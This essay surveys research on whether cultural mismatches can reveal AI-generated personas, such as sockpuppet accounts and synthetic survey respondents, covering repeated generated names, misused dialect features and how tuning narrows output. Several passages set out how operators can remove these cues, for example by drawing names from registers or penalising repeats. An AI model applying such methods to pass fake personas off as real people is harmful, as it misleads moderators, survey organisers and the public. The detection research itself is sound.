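# Cultural implausibility as a sign of AI-generated personas, and whether it will last

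## What cultural implausibility is and why language models produce it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can invent people on request. Each invented person, or persona, can have a name, a home town, a way of speaking and a set of opinions, and the model can keep writing in that character indefinitely. Cultural implausibility is a mismatch between the culture a persona claims and its name, language, knowledge or social details. Moderators and survey organisers are interested in such mismatches because they may show that the person is invented.

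Anya Thompson is a persona made up for this example. She is 61, comes from an old Leeds family in the north of England, and has retired from a school kitchen. In an online argument about bus fares, she writes that her hip is on the mend, knock on wood, and that she will soon be riding the metro into town again. Her name is unlikely, since Anya is a Russian short form of Anna that few Yorkshire parents chose in the 1960s. The idiom is American; a woman of her age and place would normally say "touch wood". The metro is the strongest evidence that she is invented, because Leeds doesn't have one. A real woman might have been named by a father who read Chekhov, and she might have picked up the idiom from television.

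Language models have made errors similar to at least two of these. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, asked Gemma, a small Google model, for a random English first name. It gave "Anya" a probability of about 40%, though no baby in their sample of 2022 US births had that name. In *Insidious by Design* (2026), a study of stories that models wrote from South African names, ChatGPT had one character live in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park.

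Anya's role depends on who uses her. If a lobbyist posts as Anya to make opposition to the fares look local, the account is a sockpuppet, an online account whose operator pretends to be someone else. If a model fills in a questionnaire as Anya, it is a synthetic respondent. Some researchers use synthetic respondents openly, to save the cost of recruiting people. Synthetic respondents also turn up covertly in panels whose organisers believe they are paying humans. Sockpuppets are much older than language models. Judith Donath's study of 1990s Usenet discussion groups, *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community*, repeated the claim that one can have as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create. Language models have removed most of the need for either.

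### Errors in one persona, patterns across many

A reader who knows Leeds needs only one message to doubt Anya. Now suppose the lobbyist corrects all three slips and orders 300 more residents. Each has an ordinary name, says "touch wood" and waits for the bus. But nearly all of them have retired from schools or hospitals, a few surnames keep recurring, and they complain about the fares in the same mild tone. No single profile contains a mistake, yet real residents differ from one another far more than these do. This lack of variation is flattening, and a reader can notice it only by seeing many of the personas together and knowing how much variation to expect. The measured repetition of characters' names and the reduced spread of answers in simulated surveys are both examples.

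Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, similarly distinguished flattening from what they call misportrayal, in which a model given an identity writes what outsiders assume the group thinks. Their studies compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities, mostly on questions with free-form answers. GPT-4, answering a question on immigration as a person with impaired vision, remarked that it could not fully see the images of crowds at the border. That answer contains no factual error, but it reflects a sighted person's idea of how impaired vision affects a political opinion, so the first form of the cue has to include implausible remarks as well as factual errors. The models date from 2023 and their scores are out of date, but the distinction does not depend on them.

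A generated population can also be demographically skewed. For *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) had five models build populations from answers to personality questionnaires. All five produced too many people who were young, educated, white and Western.

### From uneven text to a stock character

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. That text does not represent the world's speakers well. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched six pretraining collections for 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms. American spellings made up 73% of those found in Wikipedia and 87% in a collection of books. For vocabulary, the American share ranged from 61% to 75%. In 21 public datasets used for later stages of training, 76% of the forms they found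 were American. British English is among the best-documented varieties, so the speech of a single northern city is presumably represented much less well.

The small share in the data matters more because the model defaults to the majority form, sometimes even when a persona calls for another. Nayeem and Rafiei found that American English dominated when a prompt asked only for English, and that asking for British English shifted the output but did not consistently remove the American forms. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 received text in ten varieties of English and overwhelmingly replied in the standard American one. One would expect "knock on wood" from such a default. The default also affects how characters are portrayed. Writers who tried the storytelling tool in *Fabula*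 (2026) reported that characters they had deliberately left undescribed came out white and middle-class, with Western names.

The usual correction, describing the person in the prompt, tends to produce the opposite fault. *Using AI for User Representation* (2025), an analysis of 83 persona prompts, found that demographic facts made up 78 of the 150 pieces of information about the person. Such labels work poorly, Wang and colleagues explain, because authors seldom state their own race or disability when they write. A phrase like "a Black woman" therefore occurs largely in text about Black women, much of it written by outsiders. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) suggests that explicit labels may evoke stereotypes more readily than a title and a surname do. When Wang and colleagues replaced the label with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers often moved closer to those of Black participants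 but did not fully match them.

When a prompt names a culture, the model often responds with vocabulary associated with it. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of race-coded AI companions, cites earlier work in which personas labelled Asian relied on words like "immigrant" and "kimchi". *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) used a classifier to guess the culture of a story. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers masked culturally associated words, which suggests that those words carried much of the stories' cultural content. *Insidious by Design* shows models both defaulting to American settings and overusing cultural markers. One name led to a Central Park setting, while another, Mthokozisi Sithole, led to a man who whispers an affirmation in isiZulu and touches a notebook of impossibly big goals. A prompt for a Leeds pensioner could likewise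 produce an American with a Leeds address or a stereotype in a flat cap.

### How tuning narrows the output

None of this explains why 300 residents would resemble one another. Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards the model for assigning high probability to its training text and so, they argue, favours the most likely answer. I doubt that the objective alone explains the resemblance.

 

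A model that met this objective perfectly would reproduce the variety of its training text, including rare answers. In the experiment that produced "Anya", Zhang and colleagues used the same objective to make the output more varied. After further training on a sample of 200 American baby names, Gemma gave 442 different names in 1,000 attempts, up from 170. A sample of real births contained 714 different names.

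The cause more likely lies in the stages after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from human or automated judgements of which answers are better, and those judgements are themselves biased. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had scored as equally correct. The raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the response to which an untuned model assigned a higher probability. The researchers call this tendency typicality bias. They model the rating as true quality plus α times the log-probability of the text under the untuned model, and estimate α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which untuned model is used.

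Standard preference tuning maximises the rating while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point. Among answers of equal quality, the optimal result raises each original probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β, where α is how strongly ratings favour typical text, and rescales the results to sum to one. Whenever α is positive, γ exceeds 1, so common answers become more likely and rare ones less likely. Suppose three surnames suit a persona equally well and start at 50%, 30% and 20%. With γ at 3, they end at about 78%, 17% and 5%. A persona consists mostly of choices like this, where no answer is better than another and tuning therefore favours the most typical. Using a model as the rater may not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that automated judges favour text that is easy for them to predict, although in its own tests post-training barely strengthened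 that preference.

To measure how narrow the output has become, Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models from more than twenty labs 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and allowed one word in reply. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time. When asked simply to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Uneven data alone cannot explain this, because if the models had sampled words in proportion to their frequency, the leading answer would have had an average share of 12% instead of 63%.

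Twenty of the categories also appear in norms that psychologists collected from American undergraduates around 2004. In these categories, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first responses. The comparison is loose because the students were listing as many examples as they could, but a broader group of people would probably have given even more varied answers. The pattern reversed for countries, a category directly relevant to culture. Two thirds of the students named their own country, while the models named the United States twice in 820 answers and otherwise gave answers such as Japan, France and Canada. Asking for unusual answers had limited success. In an earlier round, 44 models asked for an unusual fruit named twelve different fruits, and 44% of their answers were "durian".

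Parikh's results suggest that preference tuning is less to blame than the typicality argument implies. One model, OLMo 3.1 32B, has a published copy from each stage of training. The share of its answers that matched the most common answer across the 105 models rose from 23% after pretraining to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning added only four points. Part of the first increase comes from the model learning to answer questions at all. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that fine-tuning mostly brings out leanings already present after pretraining. A single training example that likened time to a sandwich had no effect on their model, which still likened time to a river in 48% of its metaphors. The model picked up common images from one example but needed five to seven repetitions to pick up odd ones.

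The training data seem to determine the stage at which a model loses variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of a smaller OLMo model. The version fine-tuned on the output of two teacher models lost 62% of its variety of meaning at that stage and 4% in preference tuning. The other, trained on broader data, lost 38% and 23%. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises a study in which preference tuning reduced variety and fine-tuning did not. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models start out too varied, and that fine-tuning can correct either too much variety or too little. Narrowing is therefore common but not inevitable, and preference tuning is one contributor, often the smaller one. Developers have a reason to accept some narrowing,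 because in the tests by Karouzos and colleagues an automated judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the untuned model's more than 97% of the time, even as the effective number of distinct stories in a batch of sixteen fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

### Shibboleths and the cost of faking

Using a cultural detail to unmask an impostor is an old idea. Such a detail is called a shibboleth, after a story in the Book of Judges that Abdullah and Orji retell as literature rather than as verified history. In the story, the men of Gilead held a crossing of the Jordan against fugitives from the tribe of Ephraim, whom they could not recognise by sight. They made each man say "shibboleth". The Ephraimites' dialect had no "sh" sound, so they said "sibboleth" and were killed.

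The test worked because a fugitive could not learn the sound in time. A written test would have failed, since anyone can copy a letter. The spoken test would also have condemned a Gileadite with a lisp, who would have been a false positive, in this context a real person wrongly judged to be fake. Abdullah and Orji tell the story to illustrate a different harm, linguistic profiling, which means judging people by how they speak and not by what they say. The Ephraimites' accent correctly revealed their origin, and they were condemned for that alone. American landlords have screened callers by accent, and all ten models in Abdullah and Orji's study linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with worse qualities in a tenant or neighbour than standard American English.

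Donath's work on Usenet offers a theory of why some tests of this sort hold up. Borrowing from biology, she separates assessment signals from conventional ones. A stag's large antlers are an assessment signal of strength, because a weak animal could not grow and carry them. A T-shirt reading "Gold's Gym Powerlifter" is a conventional signal, because anyone can put one on. Cultural fluency used to be closer to an assessment signal. Donath suggested that a convincing performance of a social role could be one, because growing into the role takes years, though she wondered whether this would hold in text. A language model needs no extra time to learn the role, because it has already absorbed a great deal of what people in the role have written.

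In a later draft chapter, *Signals, cues and meaning*, Donath (2011) writes that for a signal to be reliable, sending it must leave honest signallers better off and dishonest ones worse off. Her examples show how this can change. A website might check a member's age with a quiz on the popular culture of different eras, which was a reasonable test in 2011 but which a current chatbot could easily pass. She also repeats two biologists' joke that the scratches tigers make on trees to show their size would stop being reliable if small tigers learned to stand on boxes.

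A cue to a fake persona therefore lasts as long as removing it takes more effort than it is worth to the faker. Anya's metro would not last, because the faker could correct it after a single search. Her idiom is slightly harder to fix, because an instruction to write British English does not always work and someone has to check the result. The 300 residents are the hardest to fix, because their operator would need to know how names, jobs and opinions are distributed in Leeds and make the whole set match those proportions in combination.

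One complication comes from Donath's distinction between signals, which people send on purpose, and evidence, which they reveal unintentionally. Anya's address is a signal, while her metro is evidence. Evidence keeps appearing as long as its cause remains, whether or not anybody is looking for it, so a careless operator may keep producing it long after a fix is available. But the causes here lie in training, and the developers who control training have their own reasons to improve it. If they do, faking becomes easier for every operator at once, including those who never knew they had a problem.

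## Names: how generated names differ from real ones

Names are the easiest part of a persona to check against reality, because governments publish counts of how many people have each name. The fullest comparison is *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, by Alejandro Mozo Quesada and two colleagues at the University of Málaga. Between May and July 2026, they had 20 models write 44,782 short stories in English, Spanish, French and German. The 20 include versions of the same model that read images or reason before they answer, so there are about ten distinct models. Most prompts gave five pictograms, as an image or a list of words, that the story had to use in order. The stories contained 88,919 characters, of whom 57,878 had proper names. The others went by a role, such as "the detective", or by a word taken from the pictograms.

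### How often two characters share a name

The researchers measure repetition with a collision rate, which they call the Slop Ratio:

SR = Σ c(c − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of named characters, c is the number with a particular name, and the sum runs over all the names. If ten characters include four called Elara, three called Leo, and one each called Maya, Jack and Ruth, the Elaras contribute 4 × 3 = 12, the Leos 3 × 2 = 6, and the other names nothing. Dividing 18 by 10 × 9 gives 0.2, so two characters picked at random from the ten have a one in five chance of sharing a name. If there were two Elaras and the other eight characters all had different names, the rate would be 2/90, or about 2%. The formula doesn't rely on a list of suspicious names, so it also picks up repeated names that nobody has noticed before.

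When the prompt gave no instruction about names, the rate averaged 7.3%, or about one pair of characters in fourteen. The average excludes Llama 3.3 70B, which seldom named anyone. The other models' rates ranged from 1.4% for a small Qwen model working from images to 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which named 75 characters Elias in about 200 stories. The rate was slightly higher with reasoning switched on in all four models that the researchers tested both ways.

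### Generated names beside registered ones

Mozo Quesada and colleagues then set the most common generated names beside those in official registers.

| Language | Most common generated names | Most common registered names | Who is in the register |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | Elara 18.0%, Tiber 12.3% | Jacob 0.7%, Michael 0.6% | US births, 2008 |
| Spanish | Leo 9.2%, Elara 5.3% | María 12.3%, José 5.5% | All residents of Spain |
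| French | Leo 16.6%, Elara 7.1% | Leo 0.7%, Gabriel 0.7% | French births, 2020 |
| German | Elias 10.0%, Elara 8.4% | Sophie 1.0%, Marie 1.0% | Berlin births, 2023 |

In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common generated names is among the five most common registered names. In French, only Leo is on both lists. It ranks first on each, but is more than twenty times as frequent in the stories as in the register. None of the top five generated English names is among the hundred most popular in the American register. The frequency of some generated names depends heavily on one model. Tiber, for instance, comes entirely from versions of Gemma 3.

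The Spanish comparison is less fair than the others because its register covers residents of all ages. *MBBQ* (2024), a test of stereotypes in several languages, takes some of its characters' names from lists of popular baby names, and Leo is fourth among boys born in Spain in 2022. The name is therefore unusual among Spanish residents as a whole but ordinary among young children. Its frequency among generated personas is still odd for either group, since no name in the three birth registers accounts for more than about 1% of babies.

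A register of real people may be the wrong comparison for stories built around pictograms, which could invite storybook names. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, compared generated stories with novels instead. They collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts as simple as "Write a story". Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 recent English-language novels, and "Elara" hardly occurred in the novels. So the models did not learn to overuse these names from published novels. The names were also far rarer in the one set of tuning data that Hamilton and Mimno could search than in the generated stories, so their frequency in that data doesn't explain the overuse either.

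### Attempts to widen the choice

The Málaga researchers compared eight ways of generating a story, starting with a plain prompt. The simplest change was an instruction to avoid clichéd names. Another prompt listed the 20 names the model used most and banned them. In another method, the model wrote the story with placeholders and filled in the names afterwards. In yet another, a reviewing program checked each name against a running count and sent the story back if the name had come up too often.

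The remaining three are versions of a method the researchers call speculative naming. The model again writes with placeholders, then proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each. The basic version picks a set according to those probabilities and keeps no record. The second version also counts names across the run, and is less likely to pick a set the more often its names have appeared in that run or in the model's earlier output. The strict version rejects any set containing a name that makes up 2% or more of the names in either the run or the earlier output, unless all five sets contain such a name.

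| Strategy | Change in collision rate (percentage points) | Attested names, English | Attested names, German |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | – | 52.2% | 42.7% |
| "Avoid clichéd names" | +1.1 | 45.6% | 42.2% |
| Ban on 20 favourites | −5.1 | 20.2% | 8.7% |
| Names filled in afterwards | −4.3 | 39.1% | 36.9% |
| Reviewing program | −6.0 | 37.7% | 20.8% |
| Five sets, no count | −6.2 | 42.7% | 38.7% |
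| Five sets, repeats penalised | −6.5 | 44.0% | 37.0% |
| Five sets, strict limit | −6.7 | 43.7% | 41.9% |

An attested name appears in an official register of real people. The English register used for this test covers births from 1880 to 2008, while the German one covers a single year in Berlin, so the columns can't be compared with each other. The changes in the collision rate are averages over all 20 models, including the Llama model excluded from the 7.3% figure. The small rise after the instruction to avoid clichés could be due to chance.

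Banning favourite names lowered total repetition but created new favourites. Gemma switched from Tiber to Hemlock, which it used 44 times, and one Qwen model switched from Elara to Zog. The collision rate due to names that were already favourites under the plain prompt fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, while the rate due to all other names rose from 0.2% to 1.4%. Llama 3.3 70B's total collision rate rose from 2.8% to 8.1%. Once the prompt raised the subject of names, the model produced 78 characters called Zorvath and 73 called Zephyrine.

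The ban may make a persona easier to recognize as fake, because it reduces a pattern visible only across many stories but adds names like Veyra and Zog, which a reader can notice in a single story. In German, the share of names found in a one-year register fell from 42.7% to 8.7%. The register omits real names that have gone out of fashion, but it also omitted them under the plain prompt, so the fall must come largely from invented or very rare names.

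Counting names across the whole run worked much better. The strict version cut the average collision rate from 7.3% to 0.4% and left the German share of attested names almost unchanged. Most of the improvement came from requesting five sets, which brought the rate to 0.8% without any count. The count matters when a model keeps reusing a favourite name. In one run of 209 stories, a small Qwen model named between 9% and 12% of the characters Elara right to the end without a count, but stopped using the name with one.

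The 0.4% figure needs qualifying because it is based on full names, so Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne count as different names. About 40% of names had two parts under speculative naming, compared with 3–5% under the plain prompt. The strict version's rate for first names alone is 1.0%, barely below the reviewing program's 1.1%.

The other qualification is that real people share names. Based on the Spanish register, two random residents have a 2% chance of sharing one of the five most common names. The 0.4% figure pools four languages, so it isn't strictly comparable. But under the strict limit no name could come close to María's 12% share, and the second most common name in the Spanish stories was Isolde. A list of Spaniards with so little repetition would look suspicious. Mozo Quesada and colleagues acknowledge that the strict version repeats names less than human fiction does, and they suggest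 the milder penalty for anyone who wants natural levels of repetition.

Little evidence shows whether readers find the new names more natural. Three people, one of them the study's first author, compared stories without knowing which method had produced them. A majority preferred the strict version's names in six comparisons and the plain prompt's in two, and four more were ties. Twelve comparisons are too few to establish a difference.

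### Names for ordinary people

These stories are all fiction, and most were written by small or cheap models. Hamilton and Mimno, who also used smaller models, say that large and small models in the same family write alike, but they give no figures. A fake account or survey respondent needs an ordinary person's name. A model asked for one would be unlikely to offer Zorvath, but it may still offer the same ordinary name repeatedly.

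For *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith asked five Claude models about 37,500 times in early 2026 for a random male or female name, without asking for a story. Marcus made up 23.6% of the male names and Amara 14.3% of the female ones. Marcus's share alone implies a collision rate of at least 5.6% among the male names, which is close to the average in the Málaga stories. With the simplest prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" all 100 times.

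Half of Smith's prompts asked the model to imagine every name from every culture and period and to choose evenly among them. Across the five models, this more than doubled the number of different names. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's names became less varied. It named 48% of the women Amara and 20% of the men Hiroshi, whereas the plain prompt had produced mostly names like Emma and James. Asking such a model for a diverse set of people could therefore produce many with the same name.

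Two of Smith's results suggest that the problem is smaller in practice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced names about as varied as an even choice among 79 names, compared with 22 for Sonnet 4.5. Adding a few unrelated words to the prompt raised the number of different names from 288 to nearly 800. Real requests for personas usually contain a lot of other text, which may have a similar effect.

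The favoured names also differ between models and change over time. In the 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Gemma favoured Anya, Llama 2 greatly overused Aurora, and Mistral overused Avery. By 2026, many characters in Gemma's stories were named Tiber. A list of suspect names therefore goes out of date quickly, but counting how often names repeat doesn't depend on which ones a model favours.

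Surnames can hide repeated first names. In *AI Names*, Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a character's name 100 times per description. The request mentioned a novel, but several of the descriptions were of ordinary people. Every software developer was Marcus Chen. Every "woman living in York, UK" was an Eleanor, with 15 different surnames, including Hartley (50 times), Whitby (13) and Thwaite (four). The collision rate for these women is 29% by full name and 100% by first name. A single Eleanor Hartley of York would seem plausible, and some of the surnames suit the place, since Whitby is a town on the Yorkshire coast and Thwaite is a common element in northern place names.

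Some surnames also recur across studies. Voss began his experiment after noticing that Claude kept proposing the surname Voss, and 31 of his 100 spaceship pilots were called Kira Voss. The Málaga stories, which other companies' models wrote, include characters called Kaelen Voss and Luna Voss. Neither study compares the surnames with a register, so it is unknown how far their frequencies differ from real ones.

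### Real names on the wrong people

A name can be in the register and still not suit the person who has it. The Málaga test of attested names would accept a retired American schoolteacher called Jayden, because thousands of boys received that name before 2008. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) contains a prompt written to prevent such errors. In it, the researchers ask a model for names that a British or American recruiter would associate with a given ethnic group, and specify that the people were born between 1970 and 2000. The names must be common in that generation, not ones that became popular only later, and the surname must come from the same country as the first name. This detail suggests that the researchers did not trust a model to match names to ages unprompted, but it doesn't show how often a model would have failed.

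A name often indicates region and religion too. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) includes lists of names meant to signal a person's faith. The 20 Christian names, such as John Smith and Mary Smith, all have English surnames, which would be unusual among Christians in Kerala. The Hindu names include Prakash Iyer, Vikram Reddy and Ravi Patel, whose surnames suggest Tamil, Telugu and Gujarati families to an Indian reader. These regional associations hardly matter in a test of religious bias, but a persona named Prakash Iyer whose biography describes an old Gujarati family would look wrong to many Indians, though not to most other people.

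National labels are even cruder. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, five models wrote children's stories for 193 nationalities, and the phrase "there lived a young boy named" appeared in stories for every nationality. The American boy might be Timmy, the Chinese one Liwei and the Indian one Arjun. Each name fits its country, but the prompt specified only the country. In one Korean story, the school was named after the hanbok, a traditional costume.

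When a prompt gives an occupation, the generated names tend to suggest a class and ethnicity. When Voss asked for a plumber, 47 of the 100 answers were called Frank and 23 were called Mario, like the plumber in the Nintendo games. Many of the surnames were Italian, Polish or Irish, and none of the plumbers had a woman's name. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) examined over 1.5 million profiles that four models wrote of people in 41 American occupations. Each profile had a name, but the study compared gender and ethnicity, not names, with labour statistics. Gemini 2.5 made 99.9% of housekeepers and 96% of cooks Hispanic. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every profile the same gender. If the names match such profiles, each will look reasonable for its bearer, but the list as a whole will have the wrong mix of genders and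 ethnicities.

The errors do not always follow the stereotype, either, so a reader who expects only stereotypes would miss some of them. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% of real developers, whereas Voss's developer was a man every time.

A list of personas would also look contrived if every name signalled the person's ethnic group. For *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), researchers asked Llama 2 for the most and least common names in various ethnic groups. The popular names it gave for African Americans and Native Americans often resembled those of European Americans, so the researchers substituted more stereotypical ones to make sure the model would recognise the group. That is sensible in a test of bias, but it would be a mistake in a simulated neighbourhood, because many real Black Americans have names that don't indicate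 their race.

The simplest way to avoid a model's favourite names is to take names from another source. The profiles in *Privasis* (2026), a synthetic dataset for privacy research, begin with a first name drawn from US Social Security records, and the model then adds a surname, a sex and an ethnicity. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) goes further and describes personas grounded in census statistics. Drawing first names at random from a register removes most of the repetition measured in this section, so looking for a high collision rate will catch only people who let the model choose the names. The rest of a profile may still not suit the name, but a mismatch is weak evidence that any one profile is generated, because real people take a spouse's surname, convert, emigrate, or have parents with unusual taste.

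## Dialect: how models write regional and ethnic varieties

An operator can copy a persona's name from a register, but the model has to produce the persona's dialect afresh in every message. Linguists identify a dialect partly by its grammatical features. In African American English, for example, "he be working" means that he works regularly, not that he is working now. A persona that uses such a feature wrongly, or never uses it, may sound false to people who grew up with the dialect.

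Researchers test generated dialect either by counting its features and comparing the counts with those in real speech, or by asking speakers of the dialect how it sounds. Two teams have applied these tests to African American English written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and their results seem to contradict each other.

### Counting features

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, counted seven dialect features in text from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 27B. Each model wrote 1,000 interviews and a large set of tweets. They compared these with 272 interviews from CORAAL, a public corpus of African American speech, and 110,000 tweets, mostly from 2013, whose wording suggested African American English. The table shows five of the features for GPT-4o-mini, as the number of sentences per 10,000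 that contain each one.

| Feature | Interviews: people | Interviews: GPT-4o-mini | Tweets: people | Tweets: GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habitual "be" ("he be doing too much") | 30 | 11 | 44 | 88 |
| Omitted "is" or "are" | 355 | 633 | 255 | 255 |
| "Ain't" | 85 | 0.7 | 242 | 116 |
| Multiple negatives | 515 | 23 | 250 | 205 |
| "Done" for a completed action | 11 | 0.1 | 14 | 3 |

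In the interviews, all three models underused habitual "be", multiple negatives and "done", along with two rarer features, double comparatives ("more happier") and double modals ("might can"). They overused other features. Llama wrote "ain't" about twice as often as the speakers did, and Gemma three times as often.

GPT-4o-mini came much closer to people in the tweets than in the interviews, which may be partly because the prompts differed. The tweet prompt asked for African American Vernacular English by name. The interview prompt, as printed, told the model only that it was an African American man or woman from a particular city and should speak naturally. Some of the shortfall in the interviews may reflect the model's default to standard American English rather than an inability to write anything else.

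A model can use a dialect feature as often as real speakers do but in different grammatical contexts. In the interviews, Gemma used "ain't" with the subject "it" about eight times as often as the speakers did, and none of the models used "ain't" with "he" or "she". The stories were also predictable. In the interviews Dunlap and McCoy read closely, narrators often grew up poor on the wrong side of town and escaped through basketball or the army, and they described all this in a strikingly positive tone.

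The counts for the rarest features deserve some caution. Dunlap and McCoy checked their counting program against a few hundred hand-labelled sentences and found it 99% accurate for habitual "be". But by their own count the feature occurs in only about one spoken sentence in 340, so a program that never found it would have scored at least as well. Counting errors are much less likely to explain the gap in multiple negatives, which the speakers used more than twenty times as often as GPT-4o-mini did.

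### Asking speakers

For *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) recruited 228 Black Americans who knew African American English. Each rater saw the beginning of a real interview answer or tweet, followed by either the person's own continuation or one from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B or Mixtral 8x7B. The raters did not know which they were reading, and scored their agreement with several statements on a scale from −2 to +2.

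Raters judged whether interview continuations contained features of African American English, giving GPT-4o-mini an average of 1.18, Llama 0.86, Mixtral 0.72 and the real speakers 0.18. When asked whether the continuations sounded like something a Black American would say, they gave GPT-4o-mini 1.01 and the real speakers 0.39. For tweets, raters on balance disagreed that the real ones contained the dialect (−0.57) but agreed that GPT-4o-mini's did (0.99).

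Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the generated text was about as authentic as transcribed speech, which is a fair summary of the averages. But a score far above the real speakers' does not obviously indicate authenticity. The study did not ask raters which continuations came from a person, and a text can score highly by making its dialect more prominent than real speakers do. The transcripts also kept marks for things like laughter, which may have made the real speech look awkward.

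Some of the generated text clearly exaggerated the dialect. In one answer, Mixtral respelled "to" as "tuh" and "my" as "mah" throughout, and a rater strongly agreed that it sounded like someone making fun of Black Americans. Raters leaned slightly towards agreeing that Llama's tweets sounded this way (0.14), but clearly disagreed that the real tweets did (−0.79).

### Why the results can both be right

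The prompts in the rating study included two to five genuine exchanges or tweets as examples, whereas Dunlap and McCoy's prompts included none. When Sandoval and colleagues tried leaving the examples out, all three models refused, ignored the instructions or lost track of the conversation.

The texts also differed in length. A continuation had to stay under 125 words, perhaps ten sentences. At the rate in the interviews, a real speaker would use habitual "be" about once in 340 sentences, so no rater could have noticed that it was missing. But one well-placed "they be" is easy to notice and may be enough to make the passage convincing. The count of GPT-4o-mini's interviews covered nearly 98,000 sentences, which was enough to reveal a shortage of habitual "be".

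Real dialect speech also contains fewer dialect features than many readers probably expect. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, took 100 five-turn excerpts from CORAAL. A linguist searched them for five well-known features and found none in 37. A model that puts several features into every answer will therefore seem more dialectal than many of the people it imitates.

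The same study tested how models write when the prompt doesn't mention dialect. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini received each excerpt with a one-line summary of what the next speaker said, and wrote that turn 50 times. Between 5% and 7.5% of the generated turns contained at least one of the five features, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned first, compared with 14% of the real turns. The 14% is approximate because there were only 100 real turns, but GPT-4.1 mini clearly used the features rarely. For 61 of the excerpts, none of its 50 attempts contained a detectable one.

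A moderator could hardly use such a gap to judge a short exchange. In twenty messages, the person would use a dialect feature in about three on average, and the model in one or two. To separate the two rates with any confidence, the moderator would need a long posting history and would have to know what rate to expect.

With reasoning switched on, Gemini was the best of the systems at finding the dialect's features in real speech, yet it used them least in its own turns, so the problem was not a lack of knowledge. De Timmerman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the automated judges used in preference tuning give lower scores to African American English, and a study which found that genuine examples in pretraining text are often performances, with too little ordinary conversation. Those two causes could produce both too little dialect by default and a caricature on request.

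### Dialects from the wrong place

GPT-4o-mini did badly at Bavarian, a less documented dialect, when a native speaker judged its writing. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (Winkler, Blaschke and Plank, 2026) used the model to generate 1,500 pairs of questions and answers in Bavarian because it had done better than most of the eight other models tested, several of which wrote gibberish. The native speaker examined 100 of the pairs and classed 70% of the questions, but only 6% of the answers, as Standard German.

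In a survey for the same study, 76 dialect speakers judged nine generated answers and one that a native speaker had translated by hand. On a scale from 0 to 3, the generated answers averaged 1.1 for containing dialect, and the translation averaged 2.5. The scores for authenticity, meaning whether the respondents would say such a thing themselves, were much closer, at 1.4 for the generated answers and 1.8 for the translation.

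These averages do not measure the model's typical output, because Winkler and colleagues chose the nine answers to illustrate different faults and levels of quality, and included one in plain Standard German. A single translated answer is also weak evidence for a comparison. The individual faults are more informative. One answer used "sabbeln", a northern German word for blabbering. Another was meant to say that the beer was in the fridge, but to a Bavarian reader it meant that several people were standing in it. "I hab's vergessen" ("I forgot"), which has only one dialect word, was among the answers that respondents found most authentic.

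Beer, pretzels, meat loaf and traditional inns also came up in the Bavarian set, but the words for them never appeared in the 1,500 pairs the model wrote in Standard German. Asking for a dialect changed what the characters talked about, much as naming a nationality does.

Even the hand translation scored only 1.8 for authenticity. Its translator came from Upper Bavaria, and respondents from there rated the dialect higher than those from Lower Bavaria did. So a genuine speaker can sound wrong to people one region away, and a panel drawn from a whole state will give some real people lower scores.

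Larger and newer models have less trouble producing some kind of dialect. The evidence comes from Arabic, whose speakers mostly write formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic but talk in regional varieties. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) compared 16 models translating English into 16 dialects. Several often wrote standard Arabic even when the prompt asked for a dialect, but naming the dialect generally made the results much better. GPT-4.1 mini was one of the two best models.

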